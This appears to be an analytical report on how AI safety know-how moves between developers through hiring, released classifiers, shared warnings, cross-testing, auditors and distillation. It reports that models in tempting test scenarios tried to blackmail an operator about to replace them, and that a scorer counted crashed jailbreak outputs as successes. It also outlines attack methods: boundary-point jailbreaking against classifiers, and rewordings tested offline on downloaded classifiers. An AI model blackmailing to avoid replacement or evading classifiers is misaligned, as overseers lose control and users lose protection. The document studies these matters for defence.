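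The designers had reasons to exaggerate how much their judgement mattered, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs were at risk. But MacKenzie notes that designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that most interviewees designed very compact weapons, in which small errors can ruin the result more easily than in simpler ones.

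The comparison with AI safety also has limits. Weapons designers needed judgement partly because they could run so few tests, whereas a red-teamer can try thousands of jailbreaks in a day. Judgement should therefore matter less for faults that quick tests can reveal, and more for rare misuse or models that behave differently when they detect a test. AI developers also have much less experience to lose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has ten years' practice guarding a public chatbot.

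### Later programmes still succeeded

An obvious objection is that several countries built atomic bombs without the Americans' experience. The table gives approximate dates from MacKenzie for the five best-documented programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb | Had close contact with people who had built one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
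| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The first test in each of these countries worked. All four later programmes took longer than the first, even though they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the American project, but its leader recalled that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

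Britain's experience is more useful for judging what a company gains by hiring. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. But a group of experienced people can still lack skills that others on the same project had. None of the British scientists knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had done most of that work for the American project. The British also changed the design twice, so their bomb was not a copy.

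The founders of Livermore had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, a laboratory in the same country, but their first two tests still failed. They failed partly because Livermore had chosen a different kind of bomb, so the failures do not show what would have happened if it had tried to copy an existing design.

The dates in the table are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial task, and some had more money or urgency than others. MacKenzie accepts that these dates can't show how long the design alone would take.

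In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a design, but they did not have to cast the metal or mould the explosives, the kind of practical work that had caused the British so much trouble. Even so, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

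The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, finds that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This conclusion fits the evidence better than talk of uninvention. An AI developer without experienced safety staff is probably in a similar position. It can learn what they know, but it will repeat some of their mistakes, and these may affect its own users.

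### How hiring moves knowledge

Physicists have long hired people for skills that papers did not teach them. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. When Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked, according to Dennis.

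Economists have looked for the same effect in patents. A patent cites earlier inventions that it builds on, so citations roughly show who learned from whom. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, compared citations to important semiconductor inventions with the moves of major patent holders between firms. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and the engineers' moves helped explain how it spread there.

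Citations are an imperfect measure for safety work because they track written inventions, and this knowledge is mostly unwritten. An engineer may also join a firm because it already works on the same problem, so the firm might have cited the earlier invention even without hiring the engineer.

The law may help to explain why Silicon Valley stood out. A *non-compete clause* is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California courts refuse to enforce nearly all such clauses, while Massachusetts enforced them for most of the period in which its own technology district, Route 128 near Boston, fell behind. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this difference mattered a great deal. He reasoned that California employers each wanted to stop their engineers from leaving but could not, so knowledge spread and the whole region gained. His argument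 was legal and historical; he did not measure the effect of the rule, and the two regions differed in other ways too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's ban on non-compete clauses covers much of their staff. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they find it reasonable. A London researcher may therefore have to wait before joining a rival, and her knowledge of current attacks and models will lose value in the meantime.

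### Safety researchers who changed companies

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. They brought experience in training large language models and in shaping them with people's judgements about which answers are better.

Jan Leike has worked at all three companies. At DeepMind he contributed to an early method for training AI systems from human preferences, in a 2017 collaboration with OpenAI that also included Amodei. He later joined OpenAI, where he helped lead the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar research.

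John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He left in early 2025, after about six months, so a company that hires an expert may have only a short time to learn from them.

In these moves, senior people with years of relevant experience went from one developer to another. Outsiders cannot tell how much the new employer learned, because they cannot know which decisions at Anthropic would have gone differently without Leike.

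Knowledge can also spread without anyone changing jobs. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This is one unnamed person's anecdote, and it does not show how often this happens or how much detail gets through. If it is right, companies whose staff live in the same city and share friends would benefit most, and a developer in China would hear much less.

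### What a leaver can take

Much of what looks like one researcher's judgement depends on her colleagues, and she loses their help when she changes jobs. Younger nuclear weapons designers took their computer results to senior ones for review, and no design went into production without intensive criticism from colleagues. One designer told an anthropologist at Livermore that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. A designer who left the laboratory would have kept her own ideas but lost the colleagues who helped her reject most of them.

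Breaking up a team can destroy knowledge that its members hold only as a group. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, soon after Leike resigned. Although the members kept their skills and the company kept its files, the team's shared routines disappeared, and no rival gained them.

The law limits what employees who leave a developer may use in a new job. In the United States, a *trade secret* is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Former employees may use their general skill, but they may not copy files of attacks or training data, and they generally may not use trade secrets they have memorised either.

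Trade-secret law can also cover failures. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, trade secrets can include the results of long and expensive research showing that a process does not work. An employee who saves a new employer three months by telling it which methods failed at the old one could therefore be breaking the law.

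| What the researcher knows or has | Can she bring it? | May the new employer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| General skill in red-teaming or reading test results | Yes | Usually |
| Memory of secret designs that failed | Yes | Often not |
| Private attacks, labelled data or classifier weights | Only by copying files | No |
| Her former team's habits of working together | No | Only if it rebuilds them |

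Companies find the second row hard to enforce. If a researcher quietly steers her new colleagues away from an approach she knows will fail, her old employer has no file transfer to detect. The federal trade-secrets statute of 2016 also does not let courts bar someone from taking a job. Courts may set conditions on the job, but only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because she knows them. Gilson thought trade-secret law was too weak to keep knowledge inside companies, which is why he gave so much importance to non-compete clauses.

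### When a machine takes over a skill

Some skills become less scarce when someone builds a machine that does the work. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

Buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and computer programs relevant to weapons design. By then it had produced at least five designs, but no practical final design. MacKenzie attributes the slow progress partly to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced the programme to use a harder method of obtaining nuclear material.

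AI systems that do research could make safety experience less scarce in the same way. The evidence so far comes from tasks where a computer can score each attempt.

### A program that redesigned a probe

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The system scores each version and gives the model high-scoring ones as examples for writing the next. Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a simple attention probe and let it try about 2,500 designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

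The table compares AlphaEvolve's results with the researchers' own. The overall error is the weighted error that the researchers used to compare their probes. AlphaEvolve optimized for a somewhat different weighting because the team ran the search early in the project.

| Probe | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
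| Attention probe, the starting point | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the search | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the search | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 0.1% |
| Probe that the researchers selected | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 0.6% |

AlphaEvolve's final probe was trained only on short prompts, which take far less compute, but it came close to the probe trained on long prompts. It also did about as well as the probe the researchers selected, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance. The search closed roughly half of the gap between the starting probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible.

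The system also arrived at one of Kramár's own ideas, which is to use the highest-scoring parts of a text instead of averaging over all of it. A developer without Kramár could therefore have reached a similar design by running a search. This is the best evidence that such systems can replace part of what an experienced researcher knows.

The column for known jailbreaks is a warning, however. AlphaEvolve's score did not include them, so someone had to think of checking them separately. Partway through the search, AlphaEvolve produced a probe that beat the starting point overall but missed 42.28 percent of known jailbreaks. Even the final version missed more than four times as many as the selected probe.

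Kramár and colleagues describe several other problems that needed human attention. The same design can do better or worse depending on its random starting weights, so some early improvements were luck, and the team had to test each design several times. In a related search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing answers as successes. Late in the main search, comments about "Holographic Attention" appeared in the programs, probably because one of the team's instructions had asked for a crazy idea.

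The researchers recommend starting with a small search, checking the results on measures that the system is not trying to improve, and fixing the scoring before running a larger search. They found this took a lot of work. It also requires much the same skill as that of the evaluator who reads 15 transcripts before believing a lower score. AlphaEvolve reduced the need for people who can design probes but still depended on people who could tell when a good score was wrong.

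### From finding a design to fixing a model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, deals with correcting a model's behaviour rather than designing a probe. It covers ten target failures and compares automated researchers with 28 human ones, though its authors urge caution about that comparison. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how much time and computing power each side has, and on whether the people already know the model and the tools.

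A target failure is one that somebody has already identified. An AI system that can fix it would save a developer much of the work of trying one remedy after another, where staff who remember earlier failures are most useful. Success would be weaker evidence that the system could notice an unfamiliar failure, or judge that a fix had made the model worse in a way that no test measured.

### Who has the models and the computing power

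If AI systems can do more of this work, a developer will need fewer experienced researchers but more access to strong models and computing power. Searching for a probe is not very demanding, because probes take little computing power to train and many companies could rent a capable model to write the candidate programs. The computing power needed rises quickly for harder tasks. Training AlphaEvolve's 2,500 designs on long prompts, for example, would have taken 22 times as much computing power per design, or as much in total as 55,000 ordinary attempts.

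Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the clearest advantage because they can use their newest models before customers can and decide how much of their own computing power to spend on safety research. They can also use versions that outsiders do not get. Kramár and colleagues worked with a "helpful-only" version of Gemini, which answers requests without the usual refusals. Such a version is useful for writing realistic attacks that a public chatbot might refuse to write.

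A smaller developer can download an open model and train it not to refuse. It can then run the same kind of search on rented chips, but with a weaker model, fewer attempts, or both. It would also need someone who knows which results to distrust, and such people are currently easiest to find at other AI developers.

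## How the know-how reaches other developers

Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders expected other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic published. Papers leave out a great deal. A developer that can't hire people who know the rest can still get some of it by downloading another company's safety classifier, exchanging findings with competitors, using testers who also work for its rivals, or training its own model on a rival's outputs.

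### Classifiers that anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model retrained as a safety classifier. It classifies a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identifies the kind of harm. For the first version, released in December 2023, Meta took opening requests from a collection that Anthropic had published and generated answers to them. Meta's red team then labelled about 14,000 examples. Meta released the trained weights but not the labelled examples. Anyone who downloads the weights can block much of what Meta's red team would have blocked, without paying for the labelling.

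The recipient can create a rough substitute for the missing data by running Llama Guard on its own requests and using the classifications as labels. It can then train a smaller or faster classifier on the labeled requests, but that classifier will also learn Llama Guard's mistakes.

Llama Guard was trained on one company's policy, so a recipient with different rules has to retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, can apply a new policy without retraining. The recipient writes the policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model with each text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI based the model on Safety Reasoner, a tool it uses on its own services.

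This release passes on judgement that a paper could not, because a model trained on many rulings about borderline requests can make similar rulings for someone else, even if nobody recorded the reasons for the original rulings. However, the weights did not come with OpenAI's internal policies, so the recipient still has to decide what to forbid.

OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard at a difficult task, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. On its own services, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only some of the content to Safety Reasoner. A developer with heavy traffic that adopts gpt-oss-safeguard would have to build those first classifiers itself.

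*GuardReasoner*, a 2025 paper from a group led by researchers in Singapore, compared released classifiers with closed models on 13 public benchmarks. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The group's own open classifier beat OpenAI's closed GPT-4o by 5.74 points on average and the released classifier Llama Guard 3 by 20.84 points, so GPT-4o was about 15 points ahead of Llama Guard 3. Training on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote helped the group's classifier outperform GPT-4o, though only on tests that the group chose. The group released the training data as well as the weights.

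The second comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, comes from the French research centre CeSIA. It found that leading general-purpose models, when simply asked whether a request was harmful, did much better than specialised detection tools then on the market.

Both studies came out before gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's own test, which counted a text as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better than GPT-5 but still got fewer than half of the texts right. None of these comparisons includes a private safeguard such as Anthropic's classifiers, because outsiders can't run those separately from Claude. They compare released classifiers with closed chatbots used as judges, which may be a lower standard than the classifiers that guard those chatbots.

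Benchmark scores also hide the part of the work that depends on real traffic. Suppose that a downloaded classifier catches 90 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On a benchmark with 1,000 texts of each kind, it catches 900 and raises 50 false alarms, for an excellent F1:

F1 = 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 50 + 100) ≈ 0.92

The 100 in the formula is the number of harmful texts the classifier missed. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The same classifier would catch 900 of them and flag about 500,000 harmless exchanges. Anthropic's production system, at its published rate, would flag about 5,000 exchanges in total. The recipient has to reduce its flags to about that level using thresholds, second-stage checks and examples from its own users.

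Some developers get less from these releases than others. Meta built Llama Guard 3 to support eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Chinese, Arabic or Japanese. Under its licence, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for permission to use it. Attackers can download the releases too. They can test large numbers of rewordings on their own copy of a classifier without risking an account ban, then send only the ones that work to a live service. Developers that use the classifier unchanged are the most exposed to this.

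### Warnings between competitors

Companies can also tell one another directly what they have found. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, about threats such as attempts to steal or misuse a model, and about new capabilities that could endanger the public.

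Such a warning can include an attack, a description of the weakness it exploits and perhaps a fix. These are withheld findings that take almost no effort to send, and they are worth sending because different developers' models share many weaknesses. The recipient still needs people who can reproduce the attack on its own system, write similar examples and retrain its classifier without blocking harmless users. A member with a strong safety team has more absorptive capacity, so it will get more out of the same warning than one with a weak team.

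The Forum publishes little about what its members exchange, so outsiders can't estimate how much the agreement has improved safety. The six signatories did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or xAI. Researchers retried successful attacks from the prompt-injection contest on a range of models, and the attacks worked most often on Alibaba's open Qwen model. Alibaba could therefore probably have learned a lot from warnings shared under the agreement.

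In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised some independent testing and early warnings when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

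### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves, and published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, were much more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, such as requests for help making drugs or planning attacks. In scenarios designed to tempt them, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them.

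OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company had built its tests around models it knew well, so neither treated the results as an exact ranking. The tests may be more useful as a source of ideas. A company tends to test for failures it has already seen, and a competitor with a different history tests for different ones. Each company learned about faults in its own models and saw which behaviours the other considered worth measuring. Other developers could read the published reports, much as they can use released evaluation tools.

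The exercise did not transfer the fixes between developers. Anthropic learned that o3 resisted certain jailbreaks better than Claude did, but a test result can't show which training examples made the difference. The exercise focused on the models, so it also revealed little about classifiers, monitoring or account reviews.

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement. The Information reported in September 2026 that they had come close to an agreement (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*). *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as still under way. Under the proposed terms, each company would test the other's commercial models through the ordinary API and not keep the other's data.

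Under those terms, knowledge would go mostly to the company that owns the model. It would receive a list of faults, while the tester would keep what its staff remembered but could not collect its rival's answers to train on. The terms also cover only models already on sale, so some users would encounter a fault before the tester could find it. Neither report describes a signed contract, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed one since.

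### A proposed standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body that would set common rules for testing and reporting. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

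Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but adds that The Next Web had not independently verified the plan. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a more detailed account in Chinese of The Information's reporting. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

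In early December 2026, the authority still appeared to be a plan. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered "a starting point for shared AI safety standards" and did not describe standards already in force. The passages quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* are general. They say that standards should suit different technical approaches and that applying them will take judgement.

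If the authority opens as planned, it will mainly spread knowledge that people can write down. A common form for incident reports would help a developer recognise that its own system has a fault a competitor has described. A newcomer could learn from a testing standard how many hours of red-teaming to pay for. Neither would supply the testers or the traffic. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though a developer could be included later if its model were capable enough. Critics of the plan worry that developers of open models will have little say in the standards.

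### What competition law lets companies share

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, and an agreement to slow development could count as an agreement on output. This matters for safety exchanges because developers could discuss both a new jailbreak and next month's release date at the same meeting.

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Amodei had asked for a waiver three days earlier. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his request as covering talks on joint limits to the pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree less than it seems, since a company could need a waiver to agree on a slowdown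 but not to send a rival a description of an attack.

Current and former officials mostly take a similar view of technical exchanges. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements and cites a 2014 policy from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to break the law by exchanging technical details such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it. They contrasted such details with information about prices, customers, costs or plans.

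Most safety findings fall on the permitted side of that line. A file of successful jailbreaks, for example, is much like a list of attack signatures. Production traffic is riskier to share, because a sample large enough to calibrate a classifier would also reveal who a company's customers are and what they use the product for. Anthropic has published relative figures for the cost of running a safeguard, but exact costs for each customer could help a rival set its prices. Competition law is therefore more likely to obstruct the sharing of data that rivals can't easily replace than of findings that companies could already send by email.

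Claims Journal reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the bill said that lawmakers had added it to an annual defence bill. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, only partly protect cooperation between competitors.

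A broader exemption has more opponents. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. On 17 November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough.

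### Testers who work for several developers

An outside tester can use what she learned at one company to help another without revealing any secrets. Suppose a tester finds that riddles in an invented language get past company A's classifier. Her contract forbids her to tell anyone else. Months later company B hires her, and she tries invented languages early because she knows from experience that they are promising. If one works, she reports the weakness in B's system to B without disclosing anything about A.

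AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, are well placed to pass safety know-how between developers. Both have tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, sometimes with access that ordinary customers don't have. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine with a known technique to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. In the prompt-injection contest, only the two institutes received every successful attack.

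AISI researchers have also shown that one attack method can work on two companies' classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes software that changes an attack a little at a time, using only whether the classifier flags each version. The software concentrates on requests that the classifier only just blocks, where a small improvement in the attack is enough to get them through. It produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and got past GPT-5's input classifier.

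The search sets off many alarms before it succeeds, so the researchers recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. Any developer can read that advice, but following it requires the monitoring and account reviews described earlier, which AISI can't supply.

FAR.AI shares more detail. A developer that receives the full version of FAR.AI's jailbreak study can see which combinations worked on competitors' models and try them on its own models.

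Testers can also spread faults, as Irregular did when the same mistaken internet connection affected more than one of its clients. Companies that share a contractor are more likely to have the same problem, but also more likely to hear about it at once.

Developers are now negotiating how much knowledge evaluators may take from one company to another. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article carrying an October 2026 Reuters report, they worry that evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to competitors. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and another would have employees watch them work. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

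Banning evaluators from working for two developers at once would slow the transfer of skill but not stop it, because evaluators would still remember what they had learned when they moved to the next client. The ban would matter most for findings that go out of date quickly. An attack that works in October may be useless by the time the evaluator starts at another company the following spring.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. They will not have access to user data, legal matters or the models' architecture. METR may publish its analysis, though Anthropic can require it to redact information in predefined categories. The evaluators could therefore learn a great deal about how Anthropic assesses risk, but they would not see the user data that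 rivals find hardest to replace.

METR has also worked at OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and then began examining Anthropic's incidents. Reuters reports that the OpenAI investigation was planned for two days but took six, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, but that fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced their editing.

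The number of people with such experience will probably grow. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If a handful of firms audit all six, the auditors will see more safety routines than any developer's employees do. A small developer that can't afford these auditors, or that government institutes don't prioritize, will benefit only from what the testers publish.

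### What a copied model learns

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might send a rival's chatbot a million questions and train its own model to give the same answers. If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the teacher refused a request and the copier kept the refusal, the student learns to refuse similar requests. Anything that isn't reflected in the text can't affect the loss.

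| Safeguard around the teacher | What the copier receives | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The refusal | To refuse similar requests |
| Reasoning about safety rules | Often a summary, or nothing | Some of the conclusions |
| Probe or classifier that cuts off an answer | A broken-off answer or an error notice | When some requests fail, but not how to detect them |
| Monitoring across accounts | Nothing | Nothing |
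| Closing an abusive account | No more answers | Nothing |

The student also gets few examples of refusals if the copier never sends requests that trigger them. A copier who wants a better programming model will send programming questions, and a million of those might produce only a few dozen refusals. Adding 1,000 harmful requests could produce about as many safety examples as the *STAR-1* dataset contains. This would take very little computing power, but a burst of harmful requests might get the copier's account closed, a risk that public safety data would avoid.

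A student model might conceivably pick up its teacher's habits from unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) tested this by prompting a model to love owls and having it write sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything suspicious and trained a second model on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models, as they would if one company copied another's. A company that trains its model on a rival's programming answers therefore can't count on getting the rival model's caution as well.

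In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also warned that models copied this way probably lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Both companies have an interest in making these accusations, because they forbid competitors to train on their outputs, lose sales to cheaper models, and want the US government to act against copying. Anthropic's figures come from its own investigation, which outsiders can't check.

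CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is the closest thing to an official measurement. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that distillation caused it. DeepSeek denies deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, and its models also differ from American ones in other aspects of their training. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which presented the results as evidence of American superiority in AI.

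DeepSeek's own small models allow a better comparison, because it made them openly by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent academic study, found that the distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. They had lost some of their refusals while learning to reason. But other kinds of further training can also weaken refusals, as *Safety Tax* found with its reasoning models, so training on a rival's answers may weaken them no more than training on one's own.

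The evidence supports a narrower claim than the companies make. A copied model lacks the original's classifiers, monitoring and account reviews, and which requests it refuses depends on what the copier asked the original and what the copier did afterwards. A copier that wants safeguards can add public safety data and a downloaded classifier. If the copier also releases the copied model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifier.

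## Whether hard-to-copy safety pays the developer that builds it

A developer may be able to profit from its safeguards if rivals cannot quickly copy the know-how behind them. The argument is that buyers can see that the product is safer and pay more for it, so the developer earns a return on its safety research. If this is right, spillovers discourage safety work less than economists would expect.

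Hard-to-copy safety may not pay the developer that builds it. Rivals can already download tools and read about designs, though they still need their own users, test results and staff. Even if a lead in safety lasts, buyers may not notice it, or may not care because the harm would fall on somebody else.

### Why companies do too little research

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives several reasons besides easy copying why companies spend too little on research. One is that research is risky, and a company can hardly insure a project against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Another is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. If a developer offered to sell a rival the description of a weakness that both their models share, the rival would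 want to know what the weakness is before agreeing on a price.

Research also helps people who never use the result itself. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out to resist heat. Another inventor who hears about it may test related metals, and the discoverer would find it very hard to charge for the hint. Similarly, Google DeepMind reported that simple probes miss attacks in long prompts, which gives other developers a reason to test long prompts even if they use a completely different safeguard.

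A company can keep its discovery private and use it to increase its own profits, but the better it protects the discovery, the less everyone else benefits. Arrow considered this wasteful, because other companies could have used the discovery too, perhaps more effectively.

This waste is smaller for sticky know-how than for withheld know-how. If teaching a rival's staff to red-team would use more resources than the rival's gain is worth, society loses nothing when the companies don't do it. But if a developer withholds a fault description that it could safely send in a minute, the rival's users needlessly lose protection.

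Fixed costs add to the problem, because a research project costs the same whether the company has one million customers or a hundred million. Trout draws on economic models in which more competition leaves each company with fewer sales, and so less to gain from such a project. Stickiness can make this worse for society, because several developers may each have to pay the fixed cost of learning the same thing.

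Trout worries less about improvements to established methods, such as training on people's preferences, than about exploratory research, such as work on controlling AI systems that can't be trusted. Stickiness probably does little to reward exploratory research, because the know-how that rivals find hardest to copy is tied to one company's models, users and staff, whereas they can learn a new scientific idea from a paper.

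### How companies profit without patents

Research managers in other industries have reported that companies can protect their returns without patents. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 managers in 130 lines of business, mostly in manufacturing, for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). The managers generally rated being first as more effective than patents. They also rated secrecy above patents for new production processes, but not for new products, which competitors can buy and take apart.

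Most safety methods resemble processes, in that customers see a chatbot's answers but not the data used to train its classifier or the routine for handling an alert. The survey therefore supports the idea that a company can profit from safety know-how while its rivals catch up. How much it earns depends on how long they take. For example, a lead worth $60 million a year brings in $15 million if rivals close the gap in three months.

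The survey measured opinions about what works and did not measure profits. It asked managers about their whole industry, which made them more willing to answer, but managers in the same industry often disagreed. It also left out companies without publicly traded securities, so it probably missed many start-ups.

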